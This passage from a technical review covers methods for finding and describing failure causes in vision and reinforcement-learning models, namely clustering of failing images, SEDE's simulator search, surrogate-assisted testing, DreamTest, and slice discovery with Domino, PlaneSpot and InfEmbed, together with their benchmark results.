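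These results are consistent with the example of the two drivers. Most of the labels in Lowe and colleagues' datasets name the main subject of the image, which pre-trained networks represent strongly. The silhouette index can be misleading when the cause of failure is a minor detail instead. The index can also be biased towards UMAP in a comparison with PCA, because UMAP packs neighbouring points tightly, which can raise the silhouette without changing which images are in which cluster. Computing the scores for both methods in the original feature space avoids this bias.

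Researchers still depend on such scores because they rarely know the true causes. *CAFD*, for instance, combines the silhouette index and a density-based score with a manual check of the final clusters. An analyst can also use the Luxembourg group's approach on a small scale by adding a few hundred failures with injected causes to the real ones, then choosing the settings that best separate the added failures by cause.

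### Rare causes

When the researchers tested causes that account for less than 10% of the failing images, the coverage of the VGG-16 pipeline fell from 100% to 85%. A safety engineer who relies on this pipeline would therefore miss roughly one in seven of these causes. Attaoui and colleagues describe the best pipelines as reliable even for rare causes, which may be true compared with the alternatives.

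Both UMAP and DBSCAN make small groups hard to find. Lowe and colleagues recommend 30 neighbours per image for UMAP, but an image from a group of 20 has at most 19 neighbours from its own group. At least a third of its links therefore lead to images with other causes and pull the small group towards the larger ones. DBSCAN may then discard the group as noise if it has fewer images than MinPts.

Lowering these settings helps find rare causes but tends to split common ones into several clusters. It may be better to cluster all the images first, then run the clustering again on only those labelled as noise. Collecting more failures also helps, because a cause that accounts for 3% of failures has nine images in a set of 300 but 90 in a set of 3,000.

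Rare causes still matter, because a cause that is rare in the test set, such as a mask, may be common on the road.

### Injected and natural causes

The researchers also applied the pipelines to failures with natural causes, meaning causes they had not injected. For these they used a looser definition of coverage, which counts a cause as covered if it has the largest share of the images in some cluster, even if that share is well below 90%. In the example with 200 images, the mask would now count as covered because it accounts for 30 of the 50 images in cluster D, and coverage would rise from 50% to 75% without any change in the clusters. Coverage of natural causes therefore cannot be compared directly with the 96.7% for injected ones. An engineer who opened cluster D would still see a mixture of masks and objects, and might not recognise either as a cause.

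Some injected causes of failure, such as poor visibility and unfamiliar objects, are also problems in real images. *What could go wrong?* (2024) clusters real driving images that are hard for models that label every pixel, and uses a language-and-image model to find sentences that describe each cluster. The descriptions include rain, fog and night, as well as tunnels, mud and reflections of light, which the models had not encountered in training.

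Natural causes of failure vary more than injected ones. Darkening a daytime photograph lowers the brightness of every pixel, while a photograph taken at night also contains headlights, reflections on wet roads and more camera noise. An injected alteration tends to shift the embeddings of all affected images in a similar direction, which makes them easy to cluster. Real night images differ more from one another and may spread over several clusters or overlap with images of rain.

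The injected causes are also easy to see, and features from a general-purpose image network are well suited to detecting them. Many of the failures that HUDD and SAFE found were subtler. A head turned almost far enough to count as another pose looks much like a head turned slightly less, and there is no particular reason to expect VGG-16 to place the two in different regions. High coverage for blur and masks is therefore weak evidence that a pipeline would also cover causes of this kind.

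Finally, purity assumes that each failure has a single cause. A model may work in darkness and on drivers wearing masks but fail when a driver wears a mask in the dark. A cluster of such images would need a label for the combination rather than for either cause alone. Injecting two alterations at once, or alterations ranging from barely visible to severe, would show how quickly purity and coverage decline as the failures become more like natural ones.

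## SEDE: searching a simulator to state the conditions of failure

Clustering puts similar failing images together but does not describe what the images in a cluster have in common. If a simulator can produce similar images, its settings can provide that description, such as "the head is turned by more than 50 degrees". SEDE, a method from the Luxembourg group, searches for settings that produce such images and then learns a rule from them. An earlier method from the group also combined search with rule learning, but it worked only on simulated scenes.

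### Decision trees that guide a search

Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, tested an automatic emergency braking system. They counted a simulated scene as a failure if the system detected a pedestrian with a certainty above 0.5 but the car still hit the person at more than 30 km/h. Nine variables described each scene, including the shape of the road, the fog, the car's speed, and the pedestrian's starting point, speed and direction. The method repeats three steps:

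1. A genetic algorithm called NSGA-II evolves the scenes. It has several fitness functions and prefers scenes that no other scene beats on one of them without doing worse on another.
2. A decision tree splits all the scenes simulated so far, one variable at a time, to separate failures from passes.
3. The search continues inside each branch end where more than half of the scenes fail.

One early tree covered 1,200 scenes, of which 21% failed. On curves with a radius of 10 to 40 metres, 41% failed. On those curves, the share rose to 51% if the pedestrian moved at 7.2 km/h or faster, and to 69% if the pedestrian's direction was also below 218.6 degrees. Following the branches from the top of the tree gives a written condition for failure.

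In 15 runs of 24 hours each, the method found 731 distinct failures, compared with 411 for NSGA-II alone. The average region of failure shrank from 17.2% of the input space in the first trees to 3.5% in the last. Three engineers at IEE, one of whom had worked on the research, found the regions understandable. They suggested a camera with a wider field of view, or a warning to drivers on curved roads. The trees also exposed a fault in the test, because curved roads were missing from the early regions of failure. An error in a sensor output had caused some collisions to count as harmless.

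In *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing*, Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on an automated parking system and found 1,733 distinct failures, compared with 639 for NSGA-II. But they counted two scenes as distinct if even one input value differed, and caution that moving a pedestrian slightly may produce essentially the same failure. Some failures in the original study were invalid because the pedestrian had walked into the side of the car.

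*Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* (2024) replaces the tree with a support vector machine, which can draw slanted or curved boundaries between failures and passes. A tree's boundaries are easier to read, which was a main reason Ben Abdessalem and colleagues chose it.

### From real images to simulator settings

The settings of a simulated scene are known, but a real photograph has none. The 2022 paper on SEDE describes a way around this:

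1. HUDD clusters the real test images that the network gets wrong.
2. For each cluster, a genetic algorithm searches for simulator settings that produce varied images belonging to the cluster.
3. A second search looks for a failing image close to each of these images.
4. A third search looks for an image close to each failing image that the network gets right.
5. PART, a rule-learning algorithm, finds conditions on the settings that separate the failing images from the others.
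6. The simulator produces new images that satisfy the rule, and engineers use them to retrain the network.

To decide whether a simulated image belongs to a cluster, SEDE compares heatmaps, as HUDD does. It uses the cluster's medoid, which is the image with the smallest average distance to the others, and its radius, which is the distance from the medoid to the furthest member. For a simulated image i, let

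D(i) = (distance from i to the medoid) / (radius of the cluster).

The image belongs to the cluster if D(i) is at most 1. The first search minimises D(i) for images outside the cluster. For images inside, it minimises the similarity between their settings and those of the nearest other image. This similarity is at most 1, so any image inside scores lower than any image outside. Suppose the radius is 0.10. An image at a distance of 0.25 scores 2.5. An image at 0.08 is inside, so its score is its similarity to its nearest neighbour, say 0.95. Another image inside, with different lighting, might score 0.70 and replace it. The search therefore finds images in the cluster first and then makes them more varied. If it didn't vary them, it might return 25 nearly identical faces with blue eyes, and PART might wrongly list blue eyes as a condition of failure.

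### Reading a rule

In one example, PART produced this list for a network that recognises head pose:

1. If the head is turned by more than 50.34 degrees, the network fails.
2. If the head is turned by less than 13.34 degrees, the network is right.
3. If the head is tilted by more than 60 degrees and turned by more than 30, the network fails.
4. If the head is tilted by 60 degrees or less, the network is right.
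5. Otherwise, the network fails.

The first line that applies gives the prediction. For a head turned by 40 degrees and tilted by 65, line 3 predicts a failure. If the same head is tilted by only 20 degrees, line 4 predicts a correct answer. A head turned by 20 degrees and tilted by 65 matches none of the first four lines, so line 5 predicts a failure. The 30-degree limit in line 3 therefore makes no difference, and the list reduces to

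turn > 50.34, or (turn ≥ 13.34 and tilt > 60).

In the same example, all the failing faces also look upward by more than 10 degrees. PART omits this because the similar non-failing faces look upward too. For every setting that PART omits, SEDE adds the range of values found among the failing images, so the full condition also requires the face to look upward by more than 10 degrees.

The decimals are more precise than the data can support. Each search keeps a population of 25 images, so PART learns a rule from at most 25 failing and 25 non-failing images. PART can choose from 13 or 23 settings, depending on the simulator, so some may separate the two groups by chance.

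### How often the network fails when a rule applies

The researchers tried SEDE on two head-pose networks and one that locates 27 points on the face. All three had learned from simulated images and then from real ones. SEDE produced images belonging to 27 of the 31 clusters, and found failing images for 26 of those. For each of the 26 resulting rules, the researchers generated 500 images that satisfied it and compared the network's accuracy on them with its accuracy on random simulated images:

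| Network | Random images | Images that satisfy a rule (average) | Lowest and highest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simple simulator | 87.0% | 50.0% | 6.2% and 79.8% |
| Head pose, detailed simulator | 85.2% | 49.2% | 34.0% and 66.6% |
| Facial features | 43.2% | 26.0% | 2.0% and 39.2% |

Accuracy was lower under every rule, and the difference was statistically significant for 25 of them. But the rules vary greatly in strength. The network fails on 94% of the images under the strongest head-pose rule and on 20% under the weakest. So "the network fails" in a PART list often means only that the network fails more often than usual.

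These rates provide the denominator that HUDD's clusters lack, although only for simulated images.

### What the non-failing images add

Suppose that every failing image in a cluster shows a head turned by more than 50 degrees and a lamp on the left. The failures alone do not show which of the two matters. If the third search finds images that the network gets right, with the lamp still on the left but the head turned by 48 degrees, then the lamp is not enough to cause a failure, and the boundary for head angle seems to lie near 50 degrees.

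This only resembles an experiment in which one thing changes, because the search may alter several settings at once. SEDE's measure of closeness adds to the problem because it uses the cosine of the angle between two lists of settings, which ignores their overall size. If turn and tilt were the only settings, a head turned by 40 degrees and tilted by 20 would count as identical to one turned by 20 and tilted by 10.

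This comparison does not support the ranges that SEDE adds afterwards. In the example, both the failing and the non-failing faces look upward, so the rule is not evidence that looking upward contributes to the failures. The network might fail just as often on faces that look down.

### Conditions that the simulator cannot express

SEDE found no failing images for one of the clusters it had reproduced, possibly because jewellery caused the failures and the simulator cannot draw jewellery. Here the engineer at least knows that a rule is missing. SEDE could also produce a misleading rule, which would be worse. If earrings made the network fail and were visible mainly on turned heads, SEDE might find some turned heads without earrings that also fail, and the rule would include only the head's angle.

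Zohdinasab and colleagues raise a related objection to the braking study's decision trees. The trees can use only the variables that control the simulator, which may not capture all the relevant behaviour of the system under test. DeepHyperion's maps can include behaviour such as how much a car's steering angle varies, but an engineer cannot know that variation before the drive.

### Simulated and real images

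A network can perform very differently on simulated and real images. The facial-features network was right on 80% of real test images but 43% of simulated ones. The head-pose networks were more accurate on simulated images, at about 86% compared with 51% on real ones. A setting that causes failures in the simulator may therefore matter much less in real images.

SEDE relies on heatmaps to connect the two kinds of image, but the connection can be loose. For the facial-features network, the clusters had radii of up to 75, and random failing images from the simulator were on average 42 to 73 from the medoids, so a typical failing image would count as a member of the widest clusters whatever it showed.

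The researchers tested the rules only on simulated images. A partial test on real images would be fairly easy for head pose, because the photographs come with measured head angles. An engineer could compare the failure rate of photographs that meet a rule's angle conditions with the rate for the rest. But all 500 real test images for head pose show the same person, so the result might not hold for other drivers.

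Retraining provides indirect evidence that the rules are relevant to real images. The researchers generated 50 images for each rule and added them to the training data. For comparison, they retrained other copies of each network with the same number of simulated images, chosen either at random or by HUDD. The table shows average accuracy on real test images:

| Network | Before | Random images | HUDD | SEDE |
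|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simple simulator | 51.65% | 44.33% | 45.80% | 56.15% |
| Head pose, detailed simulator | 51.03% | 55.57% | 60.65% | 69.68% |
| Facial features | 80.06% | 77.41% | 79.94% | 86.14% |

SEDE's largest gain was more than 18 percentage points. Random images made two of the networks worse, so the number of simulated images alone doesn't explain SEDE's gains, but their difficulty might. A comparison with randomly chosen simulated images that the network gets wrong would show how much the rules contribute.

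The reported gains probably overstate the improvement on new images, because the clusters came from failures in the same real test set that the researchers used to measure accuracy. They also retrained each network three times and kept the version that scored best on that test set. They did this for all three methods, so it affects the comparison between methods less than it affects the size of the gains.

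### The cost of simulation

SEDE's three searches took about 80 hours per cluster with the simple simulator, which needs 20 seconds per image, and about 400 hours with the detailed one, which needs 100 seconds. Running the detailed searches one after another for the 11 clusters of the second head-pose network would take about six months. Engineers can search several clusters in parallel, and shorter searches may be enough. With the detailed simulator, the first search had found images for all 11 clusters after 20 of its 200 hours, and the remaining time mainly produced more images and more variety.

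Other systems are even slower. Nejati and colleagues describe a satellite model that takes about an hour and a half per simulation. Running all the required experiments on it could have taken around 50 years.

Surrogates shorten the search by predicting simulation results. Of the 14 methods that Nejati and colleagues reviewed, eight use surrogates to estimate fitness, three to guide the search towards promising regions, and three to select candidates. The decision trees in the braking study belong to the second group. They direct more simulations to regions where failures are common, but don't replace any. A surrogate that estimates fitness can save far more simulations, but its predictions may be wrong, so the simulator has to confirm any failures the surrogate predicts.

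### DreamTest: searching in a learned world model

*DreamTest* tests reinforcement learning agents, programs that have learned to act by trial and error. Earlier surrogates for such agents take the configuration of a test, such as the layout of a car park, and directly predict whether the agent will fail. DreamTest instead uses a world model, a network that predicts step by step how the agent will act and how its surroundings will change. The world model learns from the agent's training log, so it needs no additional simulator runs.

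For each configuration, the world model generates several possible episodes. At every step t, it estimates the probability eₜ that the episode ends there and a failure score yₜ between 0 and 1. The score of an episode is

Σₜ eₜ yₜ,

and the score of the configuration is the average over its episodes. For example, if an episode has probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 of ending at its three steps, with failure scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, the result is 0.02 + 0.405 + 0.135 = 0.56. A search algorithm then looks for configurations with high scores.

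Generating whole episodes helps most when failure depends on a long interaction. When the researchers replaced the generated episodes with a direct prediction from the configuration, a measure of how well the surrogate ranks failures above passes fell from 0.393 to 0.177 on the driving task. The measure hardly changed for a walking humanoid, probably because its starting posture largely determines whether it falls.

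In the test described earlier, each method proposed 50 configurations for the original simulator to check. The best versions of DreamTest average the scores of ten world models, and they found more new failures than the versions with only one:

| Task | DreamTest | Best competing surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 of 50 | 11.2 of 50 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 of 50 | 17.6 of 50 |
| Driving | 12.2 of 50 | 6.8 of 50 |

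The difference on the humanoid was not statistically significant. Fewer than half of DreamTest's proposals were confirmed as new failures, although some of the others repeated failures already in the training log. The most extreme case was a genetic algorithm on the driving task, where 36.8 of the 50 proposals failed but 33.0 of those were exact repeats. The results show how well the world model predicts the simulator, but the tests used no physical car or robot, so they don't show how well either predicts reality.

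The world models can rank 3,000 configurations in about 30 seconds. Testing all of them in the driving simulator, where a run takes roughly 30 seconds, would take about 25 hours. But training the ten driving models takes about ten hours, long enough for the simulator to complete more than 1,000 runs. The best method without a surrogate found 0.7 new failures per 50 runs. At that rate, it would find about 15 in those ten hours, slightly more than DreamTest's 12.2. The time savings are therefore clearer when engineers reuse the models for many searches or when each simulation is much slower.

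To measure the variety of failures, the researchers tracked each failing episode by the car's position for parking, the torso's height for the humanoid, and the distance from the centre of the road for driving. They grouped these records with k-means and counted how many clusters each method's failures reached. They repeated this for every number of clusters from 2 to 40, because a single choice could favour one method. DreamTest reached the most clusters in most comparisons. The main exception was DreamTest with a genetic algorithm on the driving task, where its failures reached an average of 1.1 clusters, compared with 4.8 when DreamTest ranked a pool of random candidates instead.

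A method that finds more failures will usually reach more clusters, so this measure does not separate variety from quantity. The researchers also padded the shorter records with zeros so that all had the same length. Two cars that leave the road in the same way, one early and one late, can therefore fall into different clusters. The clusters show how an agent fails, but not which configurations make it fail. A decision tree trained on the confirmed failures and passes could help describe those configurations.

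## Domino and PlaneSpot: finding groups with high error in a test set

Slice discovery looks for groups of test inputs on which a model is wrong unusually often. It needs only a labeled test set, whereas SEDE needs a simulator to measure how often a network fails under a given condition. The groups also include inputs that the model gets right, so each group has a failure rate, unlike the clusters from HUDD and SAFE.

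Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, define the task formally. A slice discovery method receives a trained classifier and a set of labelled examples. It returns several slicing functions ψ, each of which marks some examples as members of a group. The model underperforms on a slice S if its accuracy inside S is lower than outside by more than a chosen margin, 10 percentage points in their experiments. The slice must also be coherent, meaning that an expert would recognise what its members share. The method succeeds if, for every such slice S, one of its functions satisfies

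P(S = 1 | ψ = 1) > β,

that is, if more than a share β of the group's members belong to the slice.

Models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays, for example, have learned to rely on chest drains, the tubes that doctors use to treat the condition. These models often miss patients who have no drain yet. A successful method would return a group made up mostly of X-rays that show collapsed lungs without drains. A group of all the misclassified X-rays would have an error rate of 100%, but its members might have nothing else in common.

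The condition doesn't require the group to cover any particular share of the slice. Ten of the 200 night images from the pedestrian example would satisfy it, but an engineer who saw only those ten might think the problem was narrower than darkness.

### How Domino works

Domino first computes embeddings with CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images that places images and texts in the same space. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained similar networks on X-rays and recordings of brain activity paired with doctors' reports. If the embeddings have more than 256 coordinates, Domino reduces them to 128 with PCA, which saves time but may discard a low-variance direction that helps identify failures.

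Domino then fits a Gaussian mixture. An ordinary mixture would group images only by appearance. Adding the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its answer is) as one more coordinate often fails too, probably because a single number has little effect on distances in a space with so many others. Domino instead uses an error-aware mixture model, in which each group j has its own distribution of correct labels and its own distribution of predictions. The fitting procedure maximises

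Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ,

where zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ its correct label and ŷᵢ the model's prediction. P(Sⱼ) is the share of the data in group j, and P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) is a bell-shaped density with a separate width for each coordinate. The exponent γ sets how much labels and predictions count compared with appearance. Eyuboglu and colleagues use γ = 10.

Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian, and the image could belong to either of two equally large groups. The embedding fits group A 1,000 times better than group B. The label fits both equally well, but the detector predicts "no pedestrian" for 10% of the images in A and 40% of those in B. With γ = 1, the prediction favours B by a factor of 4, so the image is 250 times more likely to belong to A. With γ = 10, the factor is 4¹⁰, or about a million, so the image is about 1,000 times more likely to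 belong to B. A high γ therefore groups failures of the same type even if the images look rather different, while a low γ produces groups of similar-looking images on which the detector may not underperform.

Domino fits 25 groups, many of which the model handles well. It returns those with the largest value of

Σ_c |p̂_c − p_c|,

where p_c is the share of images in the group whose correct label is c, and p̂_c is the share for which the model predicts c. If 90% of a group's images show a pedestrian but the detector reports one in only 30%, the value is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. This score can miss a group in which opposite errors cancel out. If half the images show missed pedestrians and the other half false alarms, both distributions are 50/50 and the score is zero, although every prediction is wrong. Domino makes such groups less likely by starting each one with images that have the same correct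 label and the same prediction.

To describe a group, Domino takes the average embedding of its images and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. For a group of night-time pedestrians, this removes most of the part that represents "pedestrian" and leaves the part that represents "night". Domino then returns the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with this difference. The phrases come from a prepared list, such as the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia, so Domino cannot name a property that is missing from the list.

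### Domino's own benchmark

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 trained models: 984 for photographs, 221 for chest X-rays and 30 for brain recordings. They gave the models three kinds of underperforming slice:

- rare slices, where a subclass makes up only 1% to 10% of its class
- correlation slices, where the label usually goes together with some other attribute and the slice contains the exceptions
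- noisy-label slices, where up to 30% of a subclass has wrong labels

The measure is precision-at-10, the share of a group's ten most typical members that belong to the true slice. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the first phrase it returned was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of slice.

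On rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, the mixture model reached a precision of 0.64, about twice that of the next-best method. On correlation slices, a much simpler baseline did better. It groups images by correct label and prediction, without an embedding. If a model's predictions follow the attribute correlated with the label, the model is wrong exactly when attribute and label disagree, and those images are the slice. A table of correct and predicted labels then finds the slice without clustering, although someone still has to name it.

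For models trained on photographs, CLIP embeddings did no better than those from BiT, a network that learned from images alone, but both beat the tested model's own embeddings by nearly 15 percentage points.

A trained model may underperform on slices other than the intended one, and a method that finds them gets no credit in this benchmark. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with simulated predictions whose errors outside the intended slice were random.

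### Spotlight, Barlow and PlaneSpot

Spotlight, which inspired Domino's mixture model, searches the embedding space for a region where the average loss is high. It requires the region to contain a minimum share of the data, since otherwise it could select just a handful of very bad predictions. It uses the loss but not the labels, so it cannot distinguish missed pedestrians from false alarms. Barlow splits the images with a decision tree, using features from a network that resists adversarial attacks.

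Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, introduce PlaneSpot, which clusters in only three dimensions. ("Blindspot" is their term for an underperforming slice.) PlaneSpot works on one class at a time:

1. It takes the embeddings of the images from the tested model's second-to-last layer.
2. It reduces them to two dimensions with scvis, a non-linear method that, like UMAP, tries to keep neighbours together, and rescales both to run from 0 to 1.
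3. It adds a third coordinate, w times the model's confidence in the correct class.
4. It fits Gaussian mixtures with different numbers of clusters and chooses the number with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters.
5. It ranks the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors.

The ranking takes into account both a cluster's error rate and its number of errors. A cluster with 40 errors among 50 images scores 0.8 × 40 = 32, one with 60 errors among 200 images scores 18, and one with 5 errors among 5 images scores 5.

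PlaneSpot adds a measure of error as a coordinate, the same approach that failed for Eyuboglu and colleagues. The error coordinate has a much larger effect in PlaneSpot because there are only two others. Plumb and colleagues set w to 0.025, so a completely confident and a completely unconfident prediction are only 0.025 apart on this coordinate. That small difference can still separate clusters because a Gaussian component can be very narrow in one direction.

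### The SpotCheck experiment

SpotCheck is a test with synthetic images in which Plumb and colleagues know every underperforming slice. The images show squares, rectangles, circles and text, and the model must decide whether there is a square. Six to eight features vary, such as colour, size and texture. A slice is a combination of five to seven feature values, and each model has one to three slices. The researchers created the slices by mislabelling every training image in them. The resulting models were right on about 99% of the images outside the slices and almost none inside.

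Plumb and colleagues score the results in three steps. A returned group belongs to a true slice if at least a share λₚ of its images come from that slice. A slice counts as covered if the groups that belong to it together contain at least a share λᵣ of its images. Then

discovery rate = covered slices / all true slices,

false discovery rate = returned groups that belong to no slice / all returned groups.

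The false discovery rate excludes models with a discovery rate of zero. For each remaining model, it includes only the top-ranked groups, down to the last one needed to reach that model's discovery rate.

For example, suppose a model has two slices of 100 images each, and both thresholds are 0.8. Group A contains 50 images, 45 of them from the first slice. Group B contains 40 other images, 38 of them from the first slice. Groups A and B both belong to the first slice, and together they contain 83 of its 100 images, so that slice is covered. Group C contains 60 images, 12 from the first slice and 20 from the second, so it belongs to neither. If the method ranks C between A and B, the discovery rate is 1/2 and the false discovery rate is 1/3.

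Unlike precision-at-10, these measures penalise groups that are too narrow. Plumb and colleagues describe a case in Domino's benchmark where the true slice was people wearing glasses but Domino returned only men wearing glasses. This could lead an engineer to suspect a gender bias that the model does not have.

Plumb and colleagues then repeated the experiment with bird photographs from OpenImages and with photographs from COCO, where the slices were defined by objects such as zebras or combinations such as elephants with people. They lowered the precision threshold to 0.5 for both datasets, and the coverage threshold to 0.5 for COCO and 0.3 for OpenImages.

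| Method | Synthetic: discovery rate | Synthetic: false discovery rate | COCO: discovery rate | OpenImages: discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

On COCO, even the best method missed about half of the slices despite the looser thresholds. PlaneSpot's lead over Domino there is uncertain because both rates have a standard error of 0.05. There is no false discovery rate for the photographs because the models may also have high error on natural slices that nobody has listed, and a group that matches none of the intended slices may match one of those.

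Domino's low score on synthetic images comes largely from its use of embeddings from CLIP, which was trained mainly on photographs from the web. When Plumb and colleagues used the tested model's embeddings instead, Domino's discovery rate on these images rose from 0.64 to 0.80. CLIP embeddings had worked better on the photographs in Domino's benchmark.

PlaneSpot's discovery rate also depends on its reduction to two dimensions with scvis. When PCA replaced scvis, the rate fell from 0.85 to 0.70 on a separate set of synthetic tests and from 0.48 to 0.33 on COCO. Keeping 16 scvis dimensions did not help, giving a rate of only 0.53 on synthetic images.

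The slices in SpotCheck are unusually severe, which probably makes them easier to find than natural ones. Plumb and colleagues also tried milder ways to create them. The model learned all the intended slices in 36 of 50 tests when half of the labels in a slice were wrong, and in 5 of 50 when 30% were wrong. Leaving the slice out of the training data never worked.

### Several, narrow and merged slices

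All four methods covered a smaller share of the slices when a model had more of them, and their false discovery rates rose. The main reason is that they merge slices. On average, 57% of the images in the slices that PlaneSpot missed were in groups that mixed several true slices, compared with 33% to 39% for the other methods. Plumb and colleagues plotted the ten tests where PlaneSpot merged the most, and in eight of them the slices were clearly separate in the embedding, so the clustering had merged them.

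The information about errors may contribute to this. Giving it more weight helps separate failures from correct predictions, but also makes different failures look more alike. In PlaneSpot, images from two different slices have similarly low confidence, which brings them closer together along the third coordinate. In Domino, two slices of missed pedestrians have the same labels and the same predictions, so a high γ makes Domino more likely to group them together.

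Narrow slices are hard to find because they contain few images. Each additional yes-or-no feature in a slice's definition roughly halves the number of matching images, so a slice with seven features has about a quarter as many as one with five. Giving a small group its own cluster adds little to the likelihood of a mixture model, and this gain may not outweigh the Bayesian information criterion's penalty for an extra cluster. On synthetic images, every method except Spotlight found fewer of the narrower slices. On COCO, all four methods did worse with combinations of objects, such as elephants with people, than with single objects.

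All the methods were also worse at finding slices that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image. Networks that recognise objects often learn to ignore position, so their embeddings may retain little information about it.

Even correctly separated slices may come from the same fault. *HiBug2* (2025) describes objects with tags, such as "white" or "sitting", and looks for combinations of tags with high error. Repairing the model on one slice also improved its performance on other slices that shared a tag.

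### Choosing settings without known answers

Plumb and colleagues tuned each method on 20 synthetic tests with known slices. The discovery rate depended strongly on a single setting:

| Method | Setting | Values tried | Discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | Weight of labels and predictions (γ) | 5, 10, 15, 20 | 0.48, 0.72, 0.70, 0.60 |
| Spotlight | Minimum share of the data | 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% | 0.49, 0.88, 0.88, 0.48 |
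| PlaneSpot | Weight of confidence (w) | 0, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 | 0.57, 0.95, 0.88, 0.87 |

In practice, engineers do not know the true slices, so they cannot draw up such a table. There is also not always one best value. Spotlight did equally well on average with minimum shares of 1% and 2%, but the two settings differed clearly in how well they found slices of different widths. Engineers may need several runs with different settings to find both broad and narrow slices in a model.

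Eyuboglu and colleagues suggest lowering γ when the groups look incoherent and raising it when the model does not underperform on them. This is reasonable, but a group's error rate is misleading if the method used the errors to form the group. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is right on 90% of images of zebras with people. If a method returns only the 10% that the model gets wrong, the model appears to fail on all such images.

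Chance can also produce groups with high error. If a model is wrong on 10% of all images, a random group of 20 images has a 4% chance of containing five or more errors. Among 25 such groups, about one will have an error rate of at least 25% by chance alone. To check a group, an engineer should write down what its members share, collect new images that fit the description without looking at the model's predictions, and measure the error rate on those.

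*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) applies the same caution to language models. In one test, a search over combinations of properties found a pair associated with an error rate of 88%, and adding a third property raised the rate to 95%. The paper treats such combinations as candidates and warns that a long combination is not evidence that each property in it explains the errors.

### Grouping failures by their training data

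Domino and PlaneSpot group images that look alike and have similar predictions, but these images may fail for different reasons. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, instead group test examples that depend on the same training examples. Their method, InfEmbed, uses influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test example z would change if the developers removed a training example z′ and retrained the model:

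I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The gradient ∇L describes how the loss on one example changes when the model's weights change slightly, and the matrix H describes the curvature of the training loss. A negative value means that the training example makes the model worse on z.

Each test example has one such value for every training example, possibly millions in total. InfEmbed compresses these values into an influence embedding μ(z), usually with 100 numbers, so that the dot product μ(z′) · μ(z) approximates the influence. It then runs k-means on the influence embeddings of the test set.

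A simplified case shows why this groups failures of the same type. If InfEmbed uses only the model's last layer and ignores H, the similarity between two examples is

(y − p) · (y′ − p′) × (x · x′),

where y is the correct answer written as ones and zeros, p the predicted probabilities, and x the embedding. Suppose the detector gives one pedestrian a probability of 0.1 and another 0.2. The first factor is (0.9, −0.9) · (0.8, −0.8) = 1.44. If it gives the second pedestrian a probability of 0.95, which is correct, the factor is only 0.09. For a false alarm with a probability of 0.9, it is −1.62. Missed pedestrians therefore attract each other and repel false alarms, without a weight such as γ to tune. The second factor separates missed pedestrians whose embeddings differ.

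InfEmbed can also list a group's "opponents", the training examples that most increase its loss. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues added a mark to all training X-rays of one age group, so that the model learned to rely on the mark. InfEmbed found a group of unmarked test X-rays of that age on which the model failed, and about 80% of the group's opponents were marked images. In another case, InfEmbed put vine snakes and analogue clocks in the same group. The opponents all contained a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. The engineer still has to work out which property of the opponents is responsible for the errors, and could test the answer by removing the opponents and retraining the model.

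On Domino's benchmark, InfEmbed had a higher precision-at-10 than Domino in eight of nine combinations of data type and kind of slice. On rare slices in photographs, for example, it scored 0.65 to Domino's 0.40. On SpotCheck, Wang and colleagues report a discovery rate of 0.91 for InfEmbed, but a false discovery rate of 0.15. Their version of SpotCheck had only four varying features, and their discovery rates for Barlow, Spotlight and Domino are identical to those that Plumb and colleagues measured with six to eight. InfEmbed was therefore probably tested under different conditions from the other three methods.

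InfEmbed also needs the model's weights and training data, whereas Domino needs only its predictions.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer comparisons do not confirm PlaneSpot's lead. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, ran three of the methods on 886 photograph tests from Domino's benchmark, along with their own method, MCSD. The table shows precision-at-10:

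| Method | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Noisy-label slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |

PlaneSpot came last on all three, perhaps because of several differences from SpotCheck. Each model here has one intended slice, and Domino had already beaten PlaneSpot on COCO when there was a single broad slice. The slices here are also milder, so confidence is a weaker signal. PlaneSpot also relies on the tested model's own embeddings, which had done worse than CLIP's on these photographs.

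MCSD links each image to its nearest neighbours in an embedding, then selects a fixed share of the images with a high total loss and many links among them. It needs only a loss for each image, so it also works for tasks other than classification. On driving scenes, it found a group in which a detector's average precision for pedestrians was 53.8%, compared with 71.4% overall. The sampled images from this group were all taken at night.

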